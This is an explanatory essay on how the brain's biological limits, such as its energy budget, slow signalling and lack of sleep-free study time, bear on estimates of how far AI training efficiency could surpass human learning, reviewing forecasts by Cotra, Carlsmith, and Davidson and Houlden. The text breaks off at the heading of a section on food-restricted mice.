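# Biological limits on learning in the brain and how much efficiency AI could gain without them

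## The human brain as a yardstick for AI learning efficiency

Learning efficiency is how much capability a learner gains per unit of input. The input can be arithmetic operations, training examples, elapsed time or energy, and a learner may use one efficiently and another inefficiently. A person becomes an expert in a demanding field by about age thirty, with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. Training an artificial intelligence (AI) system to comparable skill takes far more energy and data.

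People who forecast AI progress use the brain as a yardstick. It shows that a physical device can learn as efficiently as a brain does, so if current training methods fall short of that, they have at least that much room to improve. Some forecasters also ask how far a machine could surpass the brain, and part of their answer depends on the brain's biological limits. Brains have a small energy supply, slow and noisy signals, and mostly local wiring. They also need sleep, grow on a fixed schedule, and forget. A machine might escape some of these limits, or might face equivalent limits of its own.

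Early forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil asked when computers would match the brain's processing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked instead how much computation it would take to train a system with human abilities. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces her method through two later forecasts of AI automation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, is the most explicit attempt to estimate how far AI could surpass the brain's learning efficiency.

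### Neurons, weights and operations

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) summarises how they work. A neuron receives input through branches called dendrites and sends output down a long fibre called the axon. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep different concentrations of charged atoms inside and outside, which creates a voltage across the membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charge flows in, and the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down the axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where the spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage.

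Neuroscientists often use a single number, the synaptic weight, to describe how strongly one neuron affects another through a synapse. The weight changes with the past activity of the two neurons, among other things. These changes are called synaptic plasticity, and most neuroscientists consider them the main physical basis of learning.

An artificial neural network keeps little beyond this outline. Each of its units multiplies incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. To train the network, a computer runs it on examples, measures its error and slightly adjusts every weight to reduce that error. The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second.

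Training an AI model takes far more operations than using it once. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image classifier needs about 1e10 FLOP (a 1 followed by ten zeros) to label a picture, but training it took about 1e19 FLOP, a billion times as much. A brain learns while it works, so forecasters count everything it computes from birth to expertise as its training.

The results are usually stated in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of 10, so 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000. Multiplying factors is equivalent to adding their OOMs.

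They also speak of effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explained the idea in a 2026 newsletter with a curve of capability against training compute. A better algorithm or data set shifts the curve to the left, so that developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the shift is tenfold, a training run of 1e26 FLOP reaches the capability that used to require 1e27 FLOP, so its effective compute is 1e27 FLOP. For example, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, because it learned by imitating the larger model.

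The newsletter's best guess is that software makes training about ten times more efficient each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. This is its author's personal estimate and not necessarily the view of Epoch AI as a whole. The newsletter attributes much of the gain to better data. Some of the rest appears only in large training runs. For example, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. An order of magnitude of software progress at one scale may therefore be worth more or less at another, which complicates any estimate that adds up ten of them.

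### A lifetime of learning in FLOP

The usual figure for the brain's total computation comes from Cotra's report, and Byrnes (2021) retraces the calculation in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. Cotra multiplied 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain by thirty years, or about 1e9 seconds, to get 1e24 FLOP. That is only ten times the computation DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a game-playing system, in the largest training run of 2019.

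Cotra did not think a machine could learn as much from 1e24 FLOP. She multiplied the figure by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because many AI models already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. She gave this forecasting method a weight of only 5%. She reasoned that if it were right, there was a good chance that several rich companies could already have trained a transformative AI system for between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had.

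Byrnes objects that the factor of 1,000 counts the inefficiency of computers twice, since 1e15 FLOP/s is already the compute needed to imitate neurons on a computer. He would set the factor well below 1. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate a pocket calculator transistor by transistor and get the same answer much more slowly. Similarly, engineers who understood the brain's method of learning would run it directly, without simulating the cells. The argument holds only if somebody discovers that method, which Byrnes explicitly assumes. It has little bearing on what today's networks need.

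Both sides of that exchange take 1e15 FLOP/s as given, though it is the least certain number in the calculation. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who worked alongside Cotra, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating it. He gave most weight to estimating the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. The brain has about 1e14 synapses, and each passes on roughly one spike a second. If one operation can represent a spike's effect at a synapse, the total is 1e14 FLOP/s. The total rises to 1e17 if a model needs a thousand operations per spike to capture the chemistry and timing inside the synapse.

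Carlsmith also scaled up from parts of the brain that artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina, derived an upper limit from the brain's energy supply, and made estimates from the communication between neurons. He concluded that 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s was a plausible range and that 1e15 was more likely than not to be enough. He put the chance that the task requires more than 1e21 below 10%. These figures estimate how much computing power would be enough with the right software. They don't approximate a true value, because the brain does no floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

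Later work has not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 1e16 by convention and puts the literature between 1e15 and 1e17. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, raises Carlsmith's figure by one to two OOMs on the grounds that brains are highly efficient. This is close to the adjustment that Byrnes regards as double counting. The result is 1e24 FLOP per year of work, or about 3e16 FLOP/s, with 2 OOMs of uncertainty either way.

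*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives much higher estimates of 8.6e16 to 1.7e18 FLOP/s by one method and 6.2e18 by another. The first method assumes that all 86 billion neurons fire at their physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second. Real neurons average roughly one spike a second, and using that rate lowers the first estimate to between 1e14 and 1e15 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range.

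Estimates are higher still for copying a brain rather than only matching its abilities. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 figures for emulation at three levels of detail: 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25 FLOP/s. In 2018, Eric Drexler compared narrow AI systems with the brain regions that do similar jobs and arrived at a figure below 1e15 FLOP/s.

### The gap between AI training and the brain

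Davidson and Houlden ask how far AI software could improve after AI systems take over AI research from people. They define the starting point as a system that could replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. In what they call "a very toy calculation", they assume training this system takes 1e28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI expected the largest developer to manage by 2030.

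They also assume that the finished system does as much useful research per operation as a human expert's brain. This roughly fits their definition. A company with 1e21 FLOP/s could run a million systems at 1e15 FLOP/s each. That would give each of a thousand researchers a thousand systems, equivalent to about 30 copies running at 30 times the speed. Under these assumptions, the machine and the expert end up equally good, but training took 1e28 FLOP for the machine and 1e24 for the expert. The brain therefore learns 10,000 times (4 OOMs) more efficiently.

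Davidson and Houlden widen this to a range of 2 to 6 OOMs to allow for uncertainty in both numbers. That range looks too narrow. Carlsmith's range for the brain implies 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP for lifetime learning, which already gives gaps of 6 to 2 OOMs with the 1e28 held fixed. This leaves no room for error in the 1e28, which is a guess about a system that nobody had built. And at 1e21 FLOP/s, the upper edge of what Carlsmith considered likely, a lifetime of learning would take 1e30 FLOP, making the brain less efficient than the AI system.

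In an earlier Forethought note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) used the same 1e24 FLOP for the brain. They compared it with GPT-6, then unreleased, which they expected OpenAI to train with 1e29 FLOP, giving a gap of 5 OOMs. The one-OOM difference between the February and August 2025 estimates comes entirely from the assumed training run.

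### Seven factors beyond the brain

Davidson and Houlden use the term "effective limits" for the point beyond which better software can extract no more capability from the same hardware. They give seven reasons to place this point above human learning. Three of the reasons concern the data a brain learns from, and the other four concern how it learns.

| Factor | Guessed gain | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
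| More data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times | A lifetime supplies very few data points per synapse |
| A larger share of relevant data | At least 3 to 10 times | An expert spends at most about 8 hours a day on focused, relevant learning |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times | Well-made teaching material, and demonstrations of more than human skill |
| Release from physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | Distance and slow signals, no weight sharing, local updates |
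| Variation between people | 3 to 10 times | Combining the mutations behind high ability might raise it much further |
| Fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | Evolution searches blindly, and the genome can hold only a short program |
| Coordination | 3 to 10 times | AI copies could exchange internal states where people have to use language |

The low ends multiply to about 7,000, just under 4 OOMs. The high ends multiply to 9e13, or 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought the top figure was extreme and suspected that some gains were counted more than once, so they cut it to 10 OOMs. This lowers the midpoint of the range from 9 OOMs to 7. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs that separate the machine from the brain gives a total of 6 to 16 OOMs. Effective compute for AI training had been growing about tenfold a year, so they equated the total with 6 to 16 years of progress at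 the recent pace.

Davidson and Houlden describe these gains as "upwards", meaning that a fixed amount of training produces a more capable system. They expect much less room for gains in the other direction, where reaching human-level ability takes ever less training, because no software could train a human-level system with the few operations that GPT-4 needs to produce a single word.

The brain's shortage of data accounts for by far the largest part of the estimated efficiency gain. This estimate relies on a rule of thumb from Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind built in 2022 to find the best balance between network size and the amount of training text. Under the rule, a network should be trained on about 20 tokens, or fragments of words, per weight. A brain has some 1e14 synapses. If each second of life counts as one data point, thirty years provide 1e9 data points, or one for every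 100,000 synapses. Under the Chinchilla rule, a much smaller network with more data could match the brain with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude fewer operations.

Davidson and Houlden concede that the brain may follow a different rule. Counting one data point per second is also arbitrary, since a second of sight and sound contains much more than a fragment of a word. Counting more data points per second would reduce the estimated shortage of data. Even if the estimate is right, the smaller network would save only operations. It would need more examples than a person ever sees to catch up, so it would use examples less efficiently.

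The table's one line on biology, the release from physical constraints, accounts for about 0.5 to 2 of the 4 to 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden include three constraints in it. Signals travel slowly across the three-dimensional brain, which rules out some algorithms. The brain cannot reuse the same weights in different places, as Transformers do. And synapses change according to what happens near them, while a computer can adjust every weight in a network from one overall error. Davidson and Houlden also name some offsetting disadvantages for AI. The first hardware to train human-level AI will have its own constraints, for instance on access to memory, and AI researchers working with existing chips will not be able to shape hardware and software together, as evolution did with the brain. They do not explain how these considerations add up to "maybe 3-100X" or give a separate figure for any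 of them.

There are no entries for the brain's 20-watt energy budget, sleep, slow maturation or forgetting. Sleep is counted at most indirectly, since the low figure of 3 for relevant data comes from comparing a person who studies 8 hours a day with a machine that runs for 24. Davidson and Houlden also attribute the data shortage to the length of a human life, noting that organisms do not live long enough to keep learning for thousands of years.

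### The dispute over the ranges

When Davidson posted the paper online, one reader asked where the ranges came from. The reader wanted to know why a better learning algorithm should be worth at most 30 times, rather than 300 or 3 million, and why better data should be worth at most 300 times. Known physical limits on computing barely constrain either number. The reader worried that people would mistake the equations and simulation built on these guesses for evidence about how large the gains could be.

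Davidson conceded much of the criticism. He had interviewed people about how learning might improve on the brain and how big each gain could be, then had reviewers look over the results. For some factors, people with relevant expertise had only made rough guesses. He called the estimate for fundamental improvements especially ungrounded, because it covered every improvement that nobody had thought to list, and he agreed that a much wider range would be reasonable. He defended the estimates based on explicit calculations, such as those for the data shortage and the hours of study. He also pointed out that 10 OOMs is already a lot compared with past efficiency gains in machine learning.

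The critic has the stronger argument about the upper ends. Most of the grounds in the table give reasons to think that a gain exists but don't establish an upper limit. For the physical constraints, they don't even establish whether the gain is nearer 3 or 100.

Another reader found that the paper's combined range, then given as 4 to 12 OOMs, should have had a high end of 14. Davidson corrected the figure and kept the cap at 10. The same reader doubted that 14 was absurd for technology at its limit, since the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. The reader also questioned the historical argument for a cap. Davidson and Houlden had cited Epoch AI's finding that training a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, became 100 times cheaper in three years, and that no much larger gain was on record. The reader objected that this finding concerns reaching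 a fixed ability at lower cost, while their estimate concerns progress to greater ability. Davidson accepted that this weakened the case against a high ceiling.

He then raised the model's ceiling from 10 to 16 OOMs above the brain and reran it. The chance that AI-run research would make more than three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of more than ten years in one rose from about 15% to roughly 25%. The ceiling therefore matters mainly for the most extreme forecasts, which depend mostly on the guesses.

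Forethought returned to the subject a year later in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which gives no new range and measures efficiency in examples rather than operations. AI systems still need much more data than a person to learn a new skill, and the essay predicts that this will remain true at least until AI matches human researchers at their own work. After that, it predicts that AI will equal or surpass people, and it cites the human brain as proof that an algorithm can learn from so little data. The essay bases this prediction on several possible routes, including language models' ability to pick up a task from material in front of them without any change to their weights. It expresses uncertainty about training a network from scratch, which is what the comparison of 1e28 with 1e24 FLOP describes, because it is unclear how much the data efficiency of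 such training has improved so far.

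## When a biological limit counts as room for improvement

Removing a biological limit could save a learner operations, examples, time or energy. Forecasts of software progress count only savings in operations or examples as software efficiency, while time and energy depend mostly on hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. One involves better AI software, and the other two involve computer chips.

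Suppose a learner needs 1e24 operations to become an expert and performs 1e15 operations per second on 20 watts. It finishes in 1e9 seconds, a little over 30 years, and uses 2e10 joules (a joule is one watt for one second). If an engineer doubles both its speed and its power use, it finishes in about 16 years, provided its experience also arrives twice as fast, but it still needs the same number of operations, the same examples and the same amount of energy.

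The table compares this change with three others under two assumptions: the number of operations is proportional to both network size and the number of examples, and examples arrive as fast as the learner can use them.

| Change to the learner | Operations | Examples | Elapsed time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the speed on twice the power | Same | Same | Half | Same |
| The same speed on half the power | Same | Same | Same | Half |
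| A learning rule that needs half the examples | Half | Half | Half | Half |
| A network a tenth the size, with three times the examples | 0.3 times | 3 times | 0.3 times | 0.3 times |

Davidson and Houlden's data-shortage factor depends on a trade like the one in the last row.

Speed and energy use still matter to a developer. With a fixed electricity supply, it can run more operations if each one uses less energy, and systems that learn faster let it try more ideas in a year. But effective compute already includes those gains as physical computation, so also adding them to software gains would count them twice.

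### Three tests for a limit

Whether a limit adds to the room for software improvement depends on three things: whether removing it would let the learner gain more capability per operation or per example, whether real machines can remove it, and whether it also helps the brain learn, so that removing it has a drawback.

The brain's 20-watt energy supply may not count as room for improvement. A brain with 40 watts could run more neurons, or run them faster, but it would also perform more operations, and its learning per operation might not change. The energy limit counts only if scarce energy led the brain to learn in a way that wastes operations or examples.

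Some biological limits don't apply to machines at all, such as the need for a head to fit through a birth canal. Others apply in a different form. Moving data takes time and energy in computer chips too, and conventional chips have a disadvantage here because they have to fetch weights from memory, while a synapse stores a weight and applies it in the same place.

Limits that also help learning are the hardest to assess. Forgetting, for example, loses useful knowledge, but it may also remove details that obscure a general rule. A machine that never forgot would keep the knowledge but lose any such benefit, so its gain would be only the difference between the two.

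### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Nobody knows what every feature of the brain is for, so it is difficult to check directly whether a feature has hidden benefits. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) suggest asking instead why a supposedly beneficial change to the human body has not already evolved. If nobody can answer, the change may well have a hidden drawback.

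*The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), a chapter by Bostrom and Sandberg, discusses human enhancement, for example through drugs or genetic changes. It introduced the challenge of explaining why evolution has not already made a proposed improvement. The chapter compares evolution to a great engineer whose work a much less talented one wants to improve. The comparison is useful because it is partly false, and people may be able to do better wherever evolution differs from a great engineer. The chapter sorts these opportunities into three kinds.

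Circumstances may have changed since the trait evolved, and the brain's energy supply is the clearest case. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in newborns. Food was often scarce for hunter-gatherers, so the extra energy for a larger or more active brain was hard to get. Where food is plentiful, such a brain would only require some extra calories. The same reasoning applies easily to a machine on mains electricity. Food scarcity explains why brains do not use more energy, but it does not show whether they would learn more from each operation if they did.

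Bostrom and colleagues do not extend this reasoning to sleep. Well-fed people could safely sleep less if sleep only saved energy, but it has other functions that scientists understand poorly. Until they know more, nobody can say what harm sleeping less would do.

The second kind of answer is that evolution favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, and people also want other things. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of mathematical ability, which might be worth having even if it reduced the number of children a person had. They add that someone has to explain how the change would reduce reproductive success and judge that effect acceptable. If nobody can explain it, the change could have a much worse unknown effect, such as a serious illness.

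The brain's limited capacity for sustained study fits this answer. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, an essay on raising human intelligence by surgery, suggests that people get bored and burn out because there is no evolutionary benefit in letting them pour all their energy into their own projects. A network in training has no such competing needs. Part of the resulting gain would be a reduction in operations, because a person's lifetime learning includes a lot of computation that is irrelevant to the job. The gain is smaller if everyday experience teaches things that the job requires.

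Finally, evolution may have had no way to produce the improvement. DNA can code only for proteins, which work in water and exert weak chemical forces. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond takes about 20 times the energy released by the reaction that powers most enzymes. Bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals but cannot join them into continuous metal. Evolution therefore could not have grown silicon chips or replaced slow nerve fibres with copper wires.

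This answer works only if evolution had no other way to get the same result. Evolution did speed up many nerve fibres by wrapping them in fatty insulation, so the lack of metal does not fully explain why signals in the brain are slow.

Evolution missed some possible improvements because natural selection works through small changes, each of which has to be worthwhile on its own. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people still have an appendix because a smaller one gets infected more often, so selection works against the intermediate steps to losing it. Beneficial mutations can also take a long time to spread. By their figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it, or about 230,000 years at 25 years a generation.

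A better learning algorithm could have been out of evolution's reach for either reason. Blocked paths are therefore the most relevant answer for software, but also the easiest to misuse, since people can defend almost any proposed improvement by claiming that evolution couldn't reach it. Bostrom and colleagues advise caution because evolution has often used primitive means to do what engineers still cannot do with advanced ones.

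### The Algernon argument

Yudkowsky had earlier stated the same suspicion as a rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He named it after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. He reasoned that evolution has probably already tried the simple mutations, so any that greatly raised intelligence must have had side effects that outweighed the benefit. The rule, which he described as a tool for people planning enhancements, has exceptions. Engineers can combine several changes that would each do harm alone, and a change that makes a person's genes less likely to spread may still benefit the person.

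Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, calls this the Algernon argument and uses it to judge drugs and supplements. Vitamin D passes because people now get much less sunlight than their ancestors did, and melatonin, a sleep hormone, passes because electric light is new. Gwern also accepts modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, arguing that its evolutionary disadvantage may be a greater need for calories. Bostrom and colleagues use modafinil as an example of when to be careful, because sleep has other functions. Their case is stronger, because trials can confirm that a drug keeps people alert without revealing what the lost sleep does to their learning.

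Hills and Hertwig's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already* (2011) approaches cognitive enhancement through evolutionary trade-offs. Attention involves one, because someone who concentrates on a page for hours notices less of everything else, and hunter-gatherers had to watch for predators. Stimulants such as methylphenidate can strengthen focus, but they do so by reducing looser thinking and awareness of the surroundings. Yudkowsky expected a similar trade-off in brain tissue, where extra neurons for one ability would have to come from another. A developer can enlarge a neural network without taking units away from another skill, though the larger network takes more operations to train.

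Critics of the Algernon argument object that evolution can get stuck before it reaches an improvement. Suppose three genes work together in the versions abc and work better as ABC, but any mixture of the two sets works worse than either. Starting from abc, any one mutation alone does harm, so natural selection may never reach ABC, even though ABC has no hidden drawback. Gwern replies that real organisms have many more genes and many more routes to a useful effect, and that only one route has to work. The Algernon argument also covers only simple changes, and moving from abc to ABC takes three mutations at once.

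The essay *What is Algernon's Law?* accepts a loose version of the rule, with much the same three exceptions as Bostrom and Sandberg. Its example of something technology can do and evolution cannot is adding iodine to salt, which greatly improved public health. This is a weak counterexample because iodine mainly helps people who would otherwise lack it, while the rule concerns raising intelligence above its normal healthy level.

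For AI, the argument is most useful where evolution could easily have loosened a limit but did not. For example, animal species differ widely in how long they sleep, so evolution can evidently adjust the amount, and the sleep that remains probably has some benefit. The argument is much weaker against a new design in different materials, because its developers can change many parts at once.

### Is the brain already near its limits?

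Jacob Cannell, who writes on AI and neuroscience, argues that the brain is already close to the practical limits of computing hardware. He was responding to a later forecast by Yudkowsky, in which an AI not much smarter than people rapidly improves itself by many orders of magnitude. Cannell took the forecast to rest partly on the claim that brains are about a million times less energy-efficient than physics permits. If so, he reasoned, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after it matched the brain, and AI might make those improvements much faster. If brains are already near the limit, hardware that matches them has little room left to improve.

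Cannell's limit applies to conventional computers, which erase information as they work and must release some heat when they do. He accepts that computers designed to avoid erasing information might eventually get past this limit, but does not expect them soon.

His critics mostly question the choice of measure. One compares the brain to a bird, which flies very efficiently per calorie, while an aeroplane burns cheap fuel and crosses the Atlantic much faster. Another argues that even a brain as efficient as its constraints allow can be easy to beat, since engineers would need to escape only one severe constraint.

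By Cannell's own figures, energy seems to restrict machines much less than it restricts animals. He estimated that about 1,000 graphics processors could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network on a megawatt, if anyone knew the right algorithm. Each copy would use a kilowatt, 50 times the brain's power. A critic put the running cost at $2,000 a year per copy, which is tiny compared with a researcher's salary. Cannell replied that energy efficiency still determines when such systems become cheap enough to matter.

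This part of the dispute concerns how many joules the hardware uses per operation, and it provides little evidence about how many operations it takes to learn a skill. Cannell argues separately that the brain's software is efficient too, though he admits this argument is less quantitative. He points out that the same evolutionary process produced both the hardware and the software over the same period. He regards the human brain as a standard primate brain scaled up, with language as the main addition, so its learning machinery is much older than the human species. He says this view led him to predict, well in advance, that AI would progress by training larger networks.

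Critics answer that people differ much more in ability than in their brains' energy use, which suggests that the software of most brains is far from the best possible. Cannell attributes the differences in ability largely to experience, which multiplies the effect of small differences between brains. He adds that evolution maintains a variety of types because abilities that need a longer childhood also delay reproduction. One critic replies that experience changes only what a brain has learned, that its architecture and reward system change at the pace of evolution, and that there is little reason to think these are close to ideal for science.

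Cannell also uses the Chinchilla rule to argue that a bigger brain would not help people much, because the human brain is already too large for the data a lifetime supplies. He notes that whales and elephants have few natural limits on brain size, yet their neuron and synapse counts levelled off at about the same order of magnitude as in humans. Another participant doubted that anyone could convert neurons and years of life into artificial units and training examples to within a factor of ten. But if Cannell is right, his argument counts against his own view of the software, since Davidson and Houlden's largest gain depends on the same mismatch between brain size and data.

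Cannell's case is weakest where it infers efficient software from efficient hardware. Signals that use less energy benefit every animal with neurons, so natural selection has favored them for hundreds of millions of years, whereas learning physics from books has been useful for only a few centuries. The brain could therefore use close to the minimum possible energy per operation and still need orders of magnitude more operations than necessary to learn a skill. Cannell expects some room for better software, but not much.

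### Hardware and algorithm evolved together

Even if the brain's learning leaves a lot of room for improvement, removing any one limit may help only a little, because the brain's way of learning evolved to suit slow hardware with a small energy supply.

A programmer who has to calculate the sine of an angle in two ticks of a processor's clock must look up the answer in a huge stored table. With 200 ticks, a short program can calculate it using almost no memory. Loosening the time limit saves no memory until the programmer replaces the table with the program. Similarly, a simulated brain with faster signals would finish learning sooner, but it would run the same algorithm and perform the same number of operations.

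Extra resources could even do harm. Yudkowsky suggested that parts of the mind may depend on a particular level of resources. If so, a person whose brain diverted neurons to one ability could lose more than they gained.

Removing several limits together could have a much larger effect than removing any one alone, because it might permit algorithms that each of those limits would rule out. Two limits can also overlap, so that removing either one would bring the same improvement. Davidson and Houlden multiply their seven factors, which is correct only if the size of each gain doesn't depend on the others.

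The estimated gain from removing a single limit therefore depends on whether the algorithm also changes. If it stays the same, faster or more energy-efficient hardware saves only time or energy. To save operations or training examples, someone has to find an algorithm that the old limit ruled out and show that it learns better.

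## The 20-watt budget for signalling between neurons

Much of the brain's power goes to the membrane pumps that maintain neurons' voltage by pushing out sodium. Sodium enters whenever a neuron fires or receives a signal, and some leaks in even when the neuron is inactive. The pumps run on ATP, a molecule that cells make using glucose and oxygen, and they remove three sodium ions for each ATP molecule they use. Researchers can therefore estimate how much energy an electrical event in the brain uses from the amount of sodium it lets in.

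### Where the power goes

*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimates how rodents use signalling energy in grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. It predicts that spikes take 47% of this energy. Another 34% goes to the receiving side of synapses, where arriving signals open channels that let sodium in, and 13% goes to holding neurons at their resting voltage.

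More sodium enters a neuron during a spike than the minimum needed to change the membrane's voltage, because potassium flows out at the same time and cancels part of the effect. Attwell and Laughlin's figure for spikes was based on the squid's giant nerve fibre, where four times the minimum enters. Later recordings from neurons in the mammalian cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, gave a factor of only 1.24. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) recalculated the budget with the new factor. The share for spikes fell to 21%, and the receiving side of synapses became the largest item at 50%.

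| Use of energy | 2001 budget | 2012 revision | 2012 revision with upkeep | Human grey matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% | 16% | 9% |
| Synapses, sending and receiving | 40% | 59% | 44% | 61% |
| Resting voltage | 13% | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| Upkeep | Not counted | Not counted | 25% | 11% |

The human figures come from *The metabolic costs of cognition*, a review by Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), which puts the whole brain's power use at about 17 watts. In white matter, which connects distant parts of the brain, signalling uses only 18% of the energy.

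The least certain item is upkeep, which includes making proteins, carrying material along axons and constantly rebuilding the cell's internal skeleton. Howarth and colleagues assumed it takes 25% of energy use but cite estimates of up to 50% for the whole brain. According to *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, about 45% of the brain's baseline energy use continues when a drug blocks the sodium pumps and signalling stops. The revised budget also totals only 27 units of ATP per gram of rat cortex, while measurements give 33 to 50. The exact percentages therefore look uncertain, although the ranking of synapses above spikes looks secure.

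In 2021 William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the human cortex's energy use into computation and communication. They estimated that computation uses 0.1 watts and communication uses 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. They counted both spikes and the release of chemicals at synapses as communication, so their split does not match the rows of the table.

### How many neurons can fire at once

If spikes use a lot of energy and the energy supply is fixed, neurons have a maximum average firing rate. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) calculated this maximum for the human cortex.

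Brain scans show that a gram of cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose a minute. Each glucose molecule yields about 30 ATP molecules, and the cortex weighs about 475 grams, so it produces 3.4e21 ATP molecules a minute. Lennie allotted half of this, 1.7e21, to the sodium pumps. Maintaining the resting voltage of the neurons and their supporting cells takes 1.3e21, which leaves 3.9e20 for restoring the sodium balance after spikes.

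He then estimated how much energy one spike uses. A human cortical neuron makes about 17,500 synapses, and its axon has about 100 millimetres of branches within the cortex. Sending a spike along those branches and triggering currents in all the receiving cells takes 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, of which the sodium pumps use 2.2 billion. Dividing the available ATP by the amount needed per spike and by 19 billion neurons gives 0.16 spikes a second per neuron, or one spike every six seconds.

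Neurons in a monkey performing a task can fire up to 100 times a second for short periods. Lennie counted 10 spikes in a fifth of a second, or 50 a second, as a strong signal. If the average is 0.16 spikes a second, at most one neuron in 312 can signal that strongly at any moment, even if all the others are silent. He therefore concluded that the limit on the share of neurons strongly active at once may be below 1%. He suggested that this limit helps explain attention, since the brain has to direct a fixed supply of energy to whichever regions the current task needs.

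The energy for spikes is the difference between two large numbers, so the result is sensitive to errors in either. If maintaining the resting voltage takes 30% less energy than Lennie thought, twice as much is left for spikes. He also took his figures for the energy per spike from the 2001 budget, which included the squid factor. Replacing that factor with 1.24 raises the average rate to about 0.22 spikes a second. When Lennie chose extreme values for several inputs, all tending to lower the energy per spike, he got 0.94 spikes a second, which would allow one neuron in 53 to signal strongly.

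*Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function* (Yu, Herman and colleagues, 2018) gives a higher estimate still, of about 1.2 spikes a second per neuron in the awake human cortex, a quarter of the rate in rats. It compared a similar budget with measurements that follow labelled carbon atoms through the brain's chemistry. Its estimate is higher than Lennie's mainly because it attributes about 70% of the cortex's energy to signalling, while Lennie left only 13% for reversing the sodium and potassium flows of spikes. At the higher rate, one neuron in 42, or a little over 2%, could signal strongly. Lennie's "fewer than 1%" is therefore probably too low, but the conclusion that only a few per cent of cortical neurons can be strongly active at once still holds.

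Both rates are far below what neurons can physically do. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) reports that a neuron would transmit the most information by firing about 250 times a second. It would transmit the most information per molecule of ATP by firing fewer than 10 times a second, as real neurons do. Many of their spikes also fail to release any chemical at a given synapse, which may be another way to save energy.

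### The small cost of concentration

Jamadar and colleagues estimate that hard thinking raises the brain's total energy use by only about 5% over rest. For a brain that uses 17 watts, this is less than one extra watt, so eight hours of concentrated study would use about 6 kilocalories more than eight hours of rest.

The increase can be larger in the regions that a task activates. Faria-Pereira and Morais (2022), in *Synapses*, cite measurements in which flickering images raised ATP production in the human visual cortex by 12 to 17%. Regions that are active at rest use less energy during a demanding task, which offsets part of the increase. The rest of the brain continues work largely unrelated to the task, such as regulating the body and consolidating memories. Nobody knows exactly how much of the baseline energy each of these jobs uses.

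Lack of fuel therefore cannot explain why people tire of studying. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey attributed mental fatigue to evolution in places where food was scarce. Over 20 days, an extra 5% adds up to a full day of the brain's energy, which could have mattered to a hungry forager. If he is right, the energy limit also restricts how many hours a day people study. Machines don't have that restriction, but Davidson and Houlden's estimate for the share of relevant data already includes the gain from removing it.

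### Food-restricted mice

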